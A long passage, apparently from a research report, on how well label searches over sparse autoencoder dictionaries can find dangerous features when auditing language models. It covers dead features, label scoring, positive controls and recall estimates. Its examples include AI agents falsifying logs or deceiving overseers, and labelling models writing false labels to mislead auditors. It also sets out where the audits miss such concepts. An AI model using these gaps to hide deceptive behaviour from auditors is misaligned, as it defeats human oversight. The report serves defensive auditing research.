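A dictionary could lose a rare concept completely and keep nearly the same score, even after the correction, because rare concepts barely affect the error. The corrected figure therefore doesn't measure the share of concepts a dictionary captures. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) lists how to measure what dictionaries miss, and how much it matters in practice, as an open problem.

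### Dead features

Dead features, which are inactive on a large sample of text, reduce the number of concepts a dictionary can represent. A dictionary of 32,000 features, 70% of them dead, can represent at most 9,600 concepts (*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). Dead features were common in the larger Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, but in recent results the share of dead features ranges from almost zero to nearly 90%. The low figures come from Qwen-Scope and *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), and the high ones from *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026), which studied one late layer of Qwen3-8B.

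| Source | Features in the dictionary | Share dead |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | 1 million | 2% |
| | 4 million | 35% |
| | 34 million | 65% |
| *Size Doesn't Matter*, standard training | 16,000 | 77.4% |
| | 49,000 | 89.4% |
| *Size Doesn't Matter*, changed scoring | 16,000 | 28.2% |
| *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* | 16,384 | At most 3 features |
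| *Qwen-Scope* | 32,000 to 128,000 | Negligible in almost all |

Tripling the size of the Qwen3-8B dictionary raised the number of live features only from about 3,700 to about 5,200. Yet Qwen-Scope, which covers the same model, reports hardly any dead features in almost all of its dictionaries. Its developers filtered out extreme activity and added a training term that revives dead features. The high rates of dead features therefore seem to reflect how researchers trained the dictionaries more than any limit on what a dictionary can hold. The model's activity also matters. The study of activation outliers trained identical autoencoders on two models and got almost no dead features on OpenAI's GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins. If the average activity is far from zero, features that point away from it are inactive from the start, and training has little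 chance to correct them.

Whether a feature counts as dead also depends on the sample. A feature for something that occurs at random, on average once in 100 million tokens, has about a 90% chance of being inactive throughout the 10 million that Templeton and colleagues used. If it is inactive, an auditor who discards dead features before labelling would discard it. Keeping it wouldn't help much, because the sample contains no passages from which to write a label.

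### Layers and model versions left out

Templeton and colleagues examined one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and that finding them in every layer with existing methods would take much more computation than training the model did. They also believed that many features are spread across several layers, and that a dictionary for one layer therefore captures only part of each.

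Coverage has improved since then. Gemma Scope 2 has dictionaries for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, but its million-feature dictionaries cover only four layers of each. The largest dictionary at any other layer has 256,000 features, so a concept that gets its own feature only in a larger dictionary would have no label there. Google also released dictionaries that span several layers and can capture features spread across them, but for the three largest models these span only the same four layers. Qwen-Scope covers every layer of seven models. For the 27-billion-parameter model, one complete set has about 80,000 features at each of 64 layers, or roughly 5 million labels to write and search.

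When McDougall and colleagues combined features from different layers, they found that some represented roughly the same concept. Searching several layers therefore gives the auditor more than one chance to find a concept, because a concept labeled poorly at one layer may be labeled better at the next. But adding up the dangerous features found at each layer counts some concepts several times.

A dictionary can also come from a different version of the model than the one being audited. Six of the seven models in Qwen-Scope are base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. An auditor who uses a base model's dictionary to examine the finished assistant could miss dangerous concepts that the later training introduced. Google released versions of its dictionaries that it trained further on conversations with the finished models.

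## How often labels fail to describe their features

Studies of label quality bear on only one factor in a search's recall, the chance that a dangerous feature has an adequate label.

Only some label errors make a search miss a dangerous feature. If a sabotage feature is labeled "server maintenance", the search doesn't return it and nobody reviews it. The reverse error only adds a minute of work for a reviewer, who sees a server maintenance feature labeled "sabotage" and rejects it. Most studies count both kinds of error together, so their error rates don't measure how often a search misses dangerous features.

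### How researchers score labels

Labels are usually scored by testing whether a reader, normally a language model called the *scorer*, can predict from the label alone when the feature is active. In simulation, the oldest method, the scorer predicts the feature's activation at every token of some test passages, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced several scoring methods that need less compute. In *detection*, the scorer reads whole passages and decides which activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, it sees passages with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those tokens activate the feature. *Embedding* scoring measures how close each passage is in meaning to the label, so it needs no such judgments.

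For a dictionary of 131,000 features from Google's Gemma 2 9B, the median label scored 74% on detection, and a quarter of labels scored below 63%. Labels assigned at random scored about 51%. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a similar median of 75% for its own features.

Paulo and colleagues estimated that labelling a million features would cost $200, while detection scoring would cost about $5,900. At that rate, detection scoring for the hypothetical audit of 10 million features would cost roughly $59,000, which a large developer could easily afford.

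In another method, a model writes new texts to fit the label, and researchers check whether those texts activate the feature. This tests the label and the feature together, since the feature may stay inactive either because the label is wrong or because the feature responds to only part of its concept.

The scores often differ for the same label. Across 800 labels, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing but only 0.44 for detection. One label, about web links containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could identify the links but not which part of each link activated the feature. An auditor can ignore that failure, since anyone searching for such links would still find the feature. Detection better measures what a label search needs, which is for the label to name the right subject, even if it doesn't identify the right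 token.

### Why a high score does not mean that a label reveals danger

Paulo and colleagues tested labels on 100 passages that activate the feature and 100 that don't. Suppose the log-tampering feature, labeled "commands for clearing log files on Linux servers", were tested this way, and 90 of the activating passages were about routine maintenance while 10 described an AI system destroying evidence of what it did. If those 10 also contained log-clearing commands, the scorer could classify all 200 passages correctly and the label would get a perfect score. If they described the tampering in plain words and the scorer got only those 10 wrong, the label would still get 95%, far above the median. In both cases a search of the labels for deception would miss the feature.

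Averaging over the whole dictionary also hides poor labels on dangerous features, because those features are such a small share of the total. Suppose a dictionary has a million features, 200 of them dangerous, and 95% of the harmless features have adequate labels. The overall rate is 95.00% if all 200 dangerous features have adequate labels and 94.99% if only 80 do, but in the second case the labels alone limit recall to about 40%.

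Dangerous features may well have worse labels than average. Paulo and colleagues wrote labels from passages of 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, and expected these labels to be poor descriptions of features that depend on longer contexts. For example, whether an agent is falsifying a log or tidying it can depend on something that happened several pages earlier.

A label's score also depends on the choice of test passages. Zhang and Wang give the example of a feature that responds to two unrelated subjects, Socrates and Los Angeles, and is active on only about one token in 10,000. A random test set will probably contain neither subject. The label "Socrates" then gets a perfect score, because the scorer correctly predicts that the feature is inactive on every passage. If the second subject were nerve agents instead of Los Angeles, the label would omit the dangerous subject and still get a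 perfect score.

One way to test a label is to have a scorer use it to rank three passages with low, medium and high activation. Across hundreds of dictionaries, scorers got the exact order right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contribute most to the activity, and 64.1% for the rest. Guessing would give 17%. Every question includes a passage with high activation, but the three passages may not include an example of the dangerous use.

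*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) also found that the choice of test passages matters a great deal. It ranked 17 scoring metrics on two GPT-2 models, in tests where the right concept was known. Correlation came first on both models, but a version that used only the strongest examples and some random ones, as in the original simulation method, came fifteenth.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), an early study of labels for individual neurons, found that high simulation scores could be misleading. It tested 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL, all with simulation scores of at least 0.8, which put them in the top 0.6%. Of the words that fitted a label, 64% activated the neuron (the label's precision), but only 50% of the words that activated the neuron fitted the label (its recall, in a different sense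 from the recall of a search). A measure combining precision and recall had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score, so even within this group a higher score did not indicate a better label.

The 50% figure is more worrying for an auditor, because a danger the label doesn't mention would be among the words outside the label. But these labels are from 2023 and describe neurons rather than features, so the result gives more reason to distrust a score than to assume any particular error rate today.

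### A check by three experts

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for diagnosing bad labels, which three interpretability researchers used on all 16,384 features of one Gemma 2 9B dictionary. For each feature, the tool showed passages sampled from four levels of activation and three labels from different language models, with the labels' fuzzing, detection and embedding scores.

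The experts first compared pairs of features with similar directions, looking for concepts that the dictionary had split arbitrarily. One expert found a feature active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", while a separate feature covered "state". The experts then judged whether each remaining feature's labels matched its passages. When the labels didn't match, the experts decided whether they had missed a pattern in the wording, missed a pattern in the context (such as topic or tone), or had no coherent pattern to describe.

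| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 (51%) | 7,567 (46%) | 7,319 (45%) |
| No coherent pattern | 7,123 (43%) | 7,369 (45%) | 7,613 (46%) |
| Labels missed a pattern in the wording | 70 (0.4%) | 1,187 (7%) | 820 (5%) |
| Labels missed a pattern in the context | 731 (4%) | 243 (1%) | 590 (4%) |
| Concept split arbitrarily | 57 (0.3%) | 18 (0.1%) | 42 (0.3%) |
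| Features that the expert placed directly | 88 | 85 | 106 |

The fourth category, where the passages share a topic or tone that the labels leave out, is the closest to a missed danger. It makes up between 3% and 8% of the features, excluding split features and those with no coherent pattern. Adding the labels that missed a pattern in the wording raises this to between 9% and 16%.

These figures are too uncertain to treat any one of them as the loss at the labelling stage. As the last row shows, each expert put only about a hundred features into a final category, and a classifier trained on that expert's judgments sorted the other 16,000 or so. For missed context, the experts identified only two, three and two features themselves, from which the classifiers produced totals of 731, 243 and 590.

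Kim and colleagues checked the results against a reference set of 233 features that at least one expert had placed directly. Claude Opus 4.8 and one of the paper's authors judged these features independently, and the author then decided the final answers. The accuracy measure was macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each category and weights all five categories equally, however rare, with 1 as a perfect score.

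The experts' complete results scored 0.37 to 0.41, barely better than the 0.36 from a rule that used only the automatic scores. Their direct judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65, while the classifiers' judgments scored only 0.23 to 0.29. Combining all three experts' results raised the overall score to 0.62, mainly because direct judgments replaced the classifiers' guesses. The reference set probably makes the classifiers look worse than they are, because the tool had steered the experts towards ambiguous features. The set also reflects one author's reading of the categories.

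Agreement between pairs of experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts disagreed mostly about how strict to be in calling a feature well explained. Each judgment took between half a minute and just over a minute on average, depending on the expert and the stage. The experts found the last stage, deciding why a label had failed, the hardest.

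The study gives good evidence that automatic scores are too lenient. Of the reference features with no coherent pattern, the score-only rule labelled 58% as well explained and correctly identified only 10% as having no pattern. The experts correctly identified 67% to 87%.

For an audit, the large group without a coherent pattern is harder to interpret. Many of these features may have no meaning that a reviewer could call dangerous. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the group may also include features with several meanings and features that make sense only through their effect on the model's output. Some of those could be dangerous. A rating of "well explained" also doesn't mean that a label would alert an auditor, because the experts compared labels with passages, not with a list of dangers.

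This study used several labelling models, which protects against mistakes made by only one of them but not against mistakes they share. Labelling models could also deliberately write false labels to mislead auditors. A recall bound calculated from honestly labelled test targets would not cover features with falsified labels.

### Labels that are too general or too narrow

A label can be roughly right and still too vague to match a search. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature whose published label was about web development instructions. A model wrote texts to fit that label, but none activated the feature, which responded to the programming language Dart. A search for Dart would have missed it. Similarly, a feature for disabling a particular safety system could be labeled "technical instructions".

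Labels can be vague because the labelling model was shown passages that vary too much. Paulo and colleagues compared labels written from the passages that activated a feature most strongly with labels written from passages across its whole range of activation. For one feature, the strongest passages produced a clear label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on detection. The wider sample produced a label about words that appear near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54, little better than chance.

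But using only the strongest passages has the opposite problem. For another feature, the label based on those passages described buffers, things that separate or protect, and scored 0.74. The wider sample showed that the feature also responded to "buff" and to the television character Buffy, and the fuller label scored 0.93. If the weaker activations had involved something dangerous, the first label would have left it out. In the study of language-specific features, labels also mainly reflected the strongest examples, which came from one or a few languages, and missed weaker ones.

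Paulo and colleagues got better scores, on average, from the wider sample. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of AI agents' use of tools, still labels its features from their top activating examples, though it treats the labels as reading aids rather than definitive names. That is reasonable for a few features in a table, but an auditor who uses labels to decide what to ignore needs more reliable ones. The auditor could write one label from the passages that activate a feature most strongly and another from the full range, then search both. The food feature and the buffer feature would then each have one good label.

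### Labels that leave out what a feature does

All the labels so far describe the text that activates a feature but not how the feature affects the model's output, which may be what makes it dangerous. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, describe a feature that is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance. When they amplified it, the model wrote about war. Together, the input and output descriptions suggest trade wars and bidding wars, which are harmless, but an auditor couldn't infer that from either description alone.

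Researchers tested two ways of writing labels based on how a feature affects the model's output. One compares the feature's direction with the model's vocabulary to find the words the feature makes more or less likely. The other amplifies the feature and records which words' probabilities change most. A language model then turns each list of words into a label.

One test of whether a label describes a feature's effect uses three sets of texts, one generated while amplifying that feature and two while amplifying random ones. A judge model picks the set that matches the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time. For features from Gemma 2's residual stream, the judge was right 49.2% of the time with labels based on activating texts, 56.5% with output-based labels from the vocabulary method, and 54.9% with output-based labels from amplification.

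Lucky guesses inflate these rates. If the judge guesses whenever a label doesn't help, a rate of 49.2% means that the label revealed the effect for only about 24% of features, and 56.5% means about 35%. Some of the failures may come from the test itself, which Gur-Arieh and colleagues call fairly noisy.

Labels written from activating texts also did not do especially well even when tested on which texts activate the feature. For each label, another model wrote five texts that should activate the feature according to the label and five that shouldn't. The label passed if average activation was higher on the first five, and about 57% of labels passed. When the labelling model saw both activating texts and output words, about 67% passed.

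Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features whose labels had passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features. For 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, for another 23% the output-based label was a more general version of the other, and for 13% they had no clear relation. So even among labels that pass the usual checks, an output-based label often adds something an auditor could search for.

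Output-based labels also partly solve the problem of dead features, since they need no activating passages. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output words to construct inputs for dead features in Gemma 2 2B, and activated 62% of those in the main stream and 9% of those in another part of the layers. Most of the successful inputs were a single word after the marker that opens a text. This shows that these features can be active, but provides little evidence about when they would be active in normal use.

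Many features have no clear effect on particular words. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured how often a feature's direction points to a coherent group of output words. About 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B met their criteria, though these shares depend on the thresholds they chose. In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from almost none in the first layers to over half in the last. Other features may change which earlier parts of the text the next layer attends to, which a list of words can't capture. A feature that made a model ignore its safety instructions might work this way.

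An auditor can test a feature's effect directly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends checking whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the behaviour, and whether its effects match its concept and no others. These checks could keep a reviewer from dismissing a returned feature too quickly. To help with features that the search misses, the auditor would have to run the checks on the whole dictionary and add the results to the labels before searching.

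### Whether there is a concept to name

Philosophers have raised a more basic objection, that a feature may not correspond to any concept a person would recognise. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that researchers use the word "feature" for both a component inside the model and a property of the text, such as positive sentiment. A label names a property of the text, so auditors who use labels to count components assume that each component represents the property its label names. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is optimistic about using features to log a model's concepts, accepts that not every feature will be a concept.

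Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, apply a stricter standard. A component represents a concept only if it is active when the concept is present and changing it changes the concept's role in the output. Automatic labels are usually based only on the first condition.

Several published features for Llama 3.1 8B had labels that described them poorly. A feature labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", apparently because it responded to the letters "coff". One labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" by itself but active on "cup of poison". Another, supposedly about climate change, was active on almost 97% of tokens. Three features in different layers had the same label but behaved differently.

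Ronge and colleagues chose these examples to show what can go wrong, so the examples can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur. They also reproduced the basic finding that some features match their labels well, including one for coffee that worked in English, German and Japanese. They argue that even a few easily found failures are concerning in safety-critical uses, and that developers should put more effort into predicting and controlling what models do than into interpreting their features.

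An auditor can accept much of this criticism and still use labels, because a label only has to match a search well enough for someone to inspect the feature. The "coff" feature does not represent coffee, but a search for coffee would find it. The poison example is more of a problem, because a search for poisoning would probably pass over a feature labelled as being about wine and coffee, and a reviewer who did open it might conclude that it responds to phrases about drinking and is harmless. Whether that label caused a miss depends on the audit's criteria, so no label score can determine it.

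## Tests with known concepts

An auditor can measure misses more directly by searching for concepts that the model is already known to represent. These are called *positive controls*, after the samples that laboratories use to check that a test works before trusting a negative result. If the search finds 90 of 100 controls, its estimated recall is 90%, with an exact lower bound of about 84% at 95% confidence. Whether those figures apply to dangerous features depends on how closely the controls resemble those features.

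### How to run the test

The auditor first lists concepts from a source outside the dictionary, such as an encyclopedia or a chemical catalogue. Choosing them by browsing the labels would bias the test, because the list would rarely include concepts whose features have bad labels.

Next, the auditor confirms that the model represents each concept. The simplest way is to prompt the model about it, but a correct answer only shows that the information is somewhere in the model, possibly at a layer that the dictionary doesn't cover. A linear probe can check the dictionary's own layer. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), Karvonen, Wright and colleagues used probes on two small models trained on records of chess and Othello games. The probes could read the contents of each square from the models' activity almost perfectly, so the dictionaries'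 worse results were not due to information missing from the models. However, probes can mislead by picking up quirks of a dataset, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026).

The auditor then makes no further changes to the labels, the judge model, the cut-off, or the rules for writing queries and reviewing results. The cut-off matters because a search that returned the whole dictionary would find every control. The search in the hypothetical audit returned only 5,000 of 10 million features, so the test has to be just as selective.

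Queries for controls should also be as broad as the real ones. An auditor looking for "hiding actions from overseers" doesn't know which features exist. Searching for "Barking and Dagenham", a London borough, is much easier because the query contains the exact name. A fairer query would be "local government areas in London", and the control would count as found if the results included the borough's feature.

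Someone other than the searchers keeps the list of controls and mixes the control queries with the real ones, so that nobody tries harder on the controls. The list should include a few concepts that can't have a feature, such as invented boroughs. If the reviewers report finding features for those, they are accepting matches too easily and the recall figure is too high.

Recording whether each missing control was lost in the dictionary, the labels or the search can help. Suppose the model knows 100 concepts, the dictionary has features for 70, 60 of those features have labels that name the concept, and the search returns 54. Recall is then 54% over the concepts in the model, 77% over the features in the dictionary and 90% over the features with good labels. An auditor who picked the controls by their labels would measure only the 90%. To identify all 70 features, the auditor can give the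 model texts about each concept, take the most active features and read the passages that activate them, without looking at the labels.

### The completeness test on Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues did part of this procedure in 2024, when they prompted Claude 3 Sonnet with each concept and had a person check the labels of the five most active features. In their largest dictionary, they found features for 60% of London boroughs, or roughly 19 of the 32. The model could name tens of streets in many boroughs, so they concluded that it contained many more features than they had found.

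They tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: elements, cities, animals and foods. They chose concepts with unambiguous one-word names and a wide range of frequencies, and counted how often each name appeared in text resembling the dictionary's training data. Common concepts usually had features, while rare ones did not.

In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. The shares of dead features that they reported give these approximate values:

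| Dictionary | Live features | One divided by live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.03 million | Once in 1.03 million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | Once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | Once in 12 million tokens |

The threshold was similar in all four categories. When Templeton and colleagues multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided, so the chance of finding a feature seems to depend mainly on that product. If all 10 million features in the hypothetical audit are live, a concept that appears once in a million tokens (a product of 10) probably has a feature, and one that appears once in 100 million tokens (a product of 0.1) probably doesn't.

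Templeton and colleagues speculate that the pattern is related to Zipf's law, under which the nth most common item in a collection is about 1/n as common as the first. If a dictionary learned the N most common concepts, the rarest of them would then have a frequency proportional to 1/N.

The relation is useful for planning an audit, but it comes from rough counts. The researchers searched for each name with a space on either side, so their count for the element lead includes the verb "to lead". They also couldn't tell whether the relation depends on a concept's frequency in the model's training data or in the autoencoder's, because the two were very similar. The distinction is important for a dangerous concept that a model learns in later training, since the concept could strongly affect the model's behavior and still be rare in the autoencoder's training text.

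A more basic limitation for an auditor is that the test finds features through prompts and never runs a label query. A search for places in London might miss even a borough with a well-labelled feature, so the 60% figure could overstate the recall of a search. The dictionary may also have had features for more than 60% of the boroughs, because the test counts a concept as missing if its feature has a poor label or ranks sixth.

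### Newer tests of named concepts

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports a more recent test, on dictionaries for GPT-2. For eight datasets with known answers, the researchers trained a classifier to predict from a single feature's activity whether a concept was present. Accuracy didn't consistently rise with dictionary size, and the pattern differed between datasets. The researchers argue that larger dictionaries may add narrower, combined concepts as well as the ones that smaller dictionaries lack.

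Image models provide similar evidence. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) compares dictionaries with concepts that other models had learned from human-supplied categories. Coverage levelled off as the dictionaries grew, although it improved when more features could be active at once. A random dictionary did not meaningfully recover the concepts, so chance alone does not explain the coverage. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses collages of distinct objects to check whether each kind of object has a feature that is active when it appears.

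These results seem to conflict with the Claude 3 Sonnet test, in which larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. The choice of concepts may explain the difference. Templeton and colleagues deliberately included many rare concepts, for which a larger dictionary can add features. If a test contains mostly common concepts, a small dictionary may already have features for them, and a larger one may only split those features. An auditor should therefore run the controls again on every new dictionary, even if it is bigger than the last.

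Artificial data gives the clearest evidence about rare concepts, because the researchers know every right answer. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, who generated activity from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and trained dictionaries with 3,200 features on it. They counted a direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with some feature was above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. When a few directions were active much more often than others, two common designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. The best design tested recovered 43%.

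The experiment shows that a dictionary can reproduce most of the activity while missing nearly all the rare concepts, even when it has enough features for every one. But the 7% is not an estimate for any language model, because the random directions had none of the correlations or hierarchies that real concepts have, and packing 32 of them into each dimension made recovery hard.

None of these tests includes a search of the labels. They measure whether a feature exists, which limits what a search can find, but they don't show how many of the existing features a search would find.

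### How the mix of controls changes the answer

Boroughs and chemical elements are convenient controls because people can list them and check the results. Dangerous concepts may be much rarer. In an invented example, a search has a recall of 98% for common concepts, 60% for middling ones and 10% for rare ones:

| | Recall | Share of controls | Share of dangerous concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 98% | 60% | 10% |
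| Middling | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Rare | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| **Overall recall** | | **78%** | **34%** |

Overall recall is the average of the groups' recall, weighted by each group's share of the concepts. For the controls it is 0.6 × 98% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.1 × 10%, or 78%. For the dangerous concepts it is 0.1 × 98% + 0.3 × 60% + 0.6 × 10%, or 34%. If the search found 40 dangerous concepts, we would estimate that it missed about 11 using the controls' recall, and about 78 using the dangerous concepts' recall.

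Adding more controls from the same mix makes the recall estimate more precise, but the estimate is still for the wrong population. For example, if the search finds 778 of 1,000 controls, the lower bound on recall for that mix is above 75%.

Reweighting the results could correct this, but the auditor doesn't know what share of dangerous concepts is rare. The concepts already found are a poor guide to that share because the search found common ones more easily. In the example, 60% of dangerous concepts are rare, but only about 18% of those found are.

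The auditor can instead divide the number found in each group by that group's recall. Of the 40 found, about 12 would be common, 21 middling and 7 rare. The estimate is then 12/0.98 + 21/0.6 + 7/0.1, or about 117 dangerous concepts, of which the search missed 77. This is close to the right answer and doesn't require assuming the mix in advance.

The estimate is least reliable for the rare group, where each concept found stands for ten. If the 10% recall comes from finding 3 of 30 rare controls, its 95% lower bound is about 2.8%. At that recall, the seven rare concepts found could represent about 250, and chance in the real search adds further uncertainty. If the search finds no rare dangerous concepts, the estimate is zero, but a search with 10% recall would miss all of them 12% of the time if there were 20.

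An auditor with a limited budget should therefore spend most of it on rare controls. The search finds nearly all the common ones, so testing another hundred of them would barely change the estimate of how much it missed.

### Matching controls to dangerous concepts

To match on frequency, the auditor has to measure how often dangerous concepts occur. Few of them have a one-word name, so a string search can't count, for example, passages in which an AI system falsifies its own logs. A language model can flag such passages in a sample of the dictionary's training text, but if they occur once in 10 million tokens, the sample needs 100 million tokens to contain about ten. For much rarer concepts, the auditor may learn only that the frequency is below some limit.

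The known concepts differ from dangerous ones in structure as well as frequency. The concepts in Templeton and colleagues' four categories are all things with names, whereas deceiving an overseer is a relation between two parties, one of whom has a false belief. An auditor could look for harmless concepts with a similar structure, such as hiding the preparations for a surprise party from the guest, or a teacher marking down a right answer because the pupil reached it by bad reasoning. Looking for features for these concepts would test a search in a more relevant way than looking for one for the London borough of Barking and Dagenham.

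Karvonen and colleagues tested dictionaries on the contents of each chess square and on strategic properties of the position, such as whether a piece is pinned. The dictionaries' scores varied greatly from one property to another. If results differ that much within a single game, an average over a few abstract controls is weak evidence about another abstract concept.

Dangerous concepts that a model acquired in later training need their own controls. Boroughs and elements come from ordinary text, so finding them is weak evidence that the search would find a concept introduced when developers turned the model into an assistant. Suitable controls might be harmless habits from the same stage of training, such as a standard way of declining a request or recommending a doctor. The developer can pick these from its training records. An outside auditor would need the developer's help to identify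 such habits, but the developer should not know which ones the auditor will test.

Matching removes only the differences that the auditor thought to measure. One concept may be recognisable from a single sentence while another, equally rare and abstract, depends on text ten pages earlier. Matched controls make the recall estimate more believable, but the bound calculated from them still assumes that no other difference affects recall.

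### Controls from harmful subjects

Using harmful concepts as controls avoids some of these problems. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) released 1,758 labelled features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba. They chose the features by activity, so the collection looks like a ready-made control set.

The selection used pairs of texts. A language model took a query about a harmful concept and wrote a second version that left out the concept but kept everything else as similar as possible. In one pair, "terrorist organizations" in the description of a shooting game became "enemy forces". The full evaluation set had 10,000 pairs, and the benchmark used for filtering covered more than 70 categories of risk.

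For each feature, the researchers counted how many of the harmful and the rewritten queries activated it. They kept features that met two conditions:

harmful queries activating it / all queries activating it > 0.75

harmful queries activating it / all harmful queries > 0.2

The two conditions concern the feature's precision and recall for the category. This recall is different from the recall of a label search. Suppose a category has 100 pairs. A feature active on 30 harmful queries and 5 rewritten ones has a precision of 86% and a recall of 30%, so the filter keeps it. A feature active on 15 harmful queries and no rewritten ones has perfect precision but a recall of only 15%, so the filter removes it. The second feature could represent one specific method of attack, and a label search is likely to miss such narrow features.

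The collection has one advantage as a control set, which is that the filter selected features by activity. The features therefore didn't need good labels to be included, and the harmful queries provide evidence of each feature's subject that doesn't depend on its label. An auditor could search the labels for "terrorism" and count how many of the relevant features are returned. For a realistic test, the auditor would also have to label the rest of the dictionary, so that the search covers harmless features too.

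But these controls would probably be too easy. Weng and colleagues trained their dictionaries on queries and responses about the same four subjects, so concepts that are rare in ordinary text were common there. By the frequency relation, such a dictionary should have many more features for those concepts than a general one. The test also couldn't reveal concepts without a feature, because every control is a feature the dictionary already has. And the four subjects differ from the main concerns of a safety audit. Weng and colleagues list deceptive alignment (a model hiding its real goals during training) and self-replication among the risks they have yet to add.

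The number of features they found also depended heavily on how they trained the dictionary. At one layer, they varied how many features could be active on each token, with 20,480 features in every dictionary:

| Features active per token | Reconstruction error | Safety features found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

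Weng and colleagues report that the dictionary that reproduced the model's activity most accurately had no safety features that passed the filter. All the dictionaries came from the same model, so this result doesn't mean the model lacked any concept of violence. An auditor could correctly report finding every dangerous feature in that dictionary, because there were none to find. Positive controls from the same subjects would reveal the problem.

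A smaller experiment in the study shows how a control can fail for unclear reasons. The researchers asked the model 50 times what each of 20 adult websites was for, and recorded three features related to such sites. The features were generally active when the model recognised a site, but they were barely active for onlyfans.com, which the model confidently classed as an adult site. Weng and colleagues suggest that the model either relied on features they had not observed or had only a weak internal link between the site and explicit content. An auditor should count a miss if the model relied on unobserved features, but if the link was weak, the site was a bad choice of control. The model's answers alone don't show which explanation is right, so the auditor would need a probe or further experiments.

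The researchers also ran the experiment on 20 invented adult sites and 20 ordinary ones. One of the three features was mostly inactive on both sets, which suggests that it responds to knowledge of real sites, although it was moderately active on some of the invented ones. Without the invented addresses, the researchers could not have distinguished a feature for known adult sites from one for addresses that look like adult sites.

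### Whether dictionaries find features named in advance

A sceptic could reject positive controls altogether, arguing that nobody has shown that sparse autoencoders reliably find features for concepts named in advance. If a dictionary divides up the model's activity differently from the way people would, its failure to match a list of human concepts may be weak evidence about how well the search works. Success on one list may also be weak evidence of success on another.

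The board games provide the best evidence for this objection and for the reply to it. The models received only lists of moves, but they tracked the contents of the board, which can be described with a precise list of properties such as "there is a knight on f3". Chess has 768 of these properties, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, and Othello has 128. Karvonen and colleagues trained over 500 dictionaries for each game.

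Their *coverage* score takes the feature that best matches each property and measures the match by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect match. Coverage is the average over all properties. A second score, *board reconstruction*, allows several features to represent one property. The researchers used 1,000 games to find every feature that was at least 95% precise for a property, then predicted in 1,000 other games that the property was present whenever any of those features was active. These were the best results:

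| | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The coverage scores support the sceptic. Probes show that the models represent nearly every property, but the best single features match those properties only about half as well as the probes do. A coverage of 0.48 could come from a mediocre match for every property, so it doesn't mean that 48% of the properties had a feature. Some of the match may be luck, because a dictionary for a model with random weights still scored 0.27 on Othello.

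The reconstruction scores support the reply that the information is in the dictionary but spread over several features. The way these features combine is encouraging for an auditor, because each is precise by itself and the property is present if any of them is active. One feature might respond to a knight on f3 when the king has castled and another to a knight on f3 early in the game. For log tampering, one feature might respond to an agent editing server logs and another to a scientist falsifying a notebook. A reviewer could recognise either as suspicious, and the features' labels might well show it. This is much better for the auditor than a concept that appears only when three harmless-looking features are active together.

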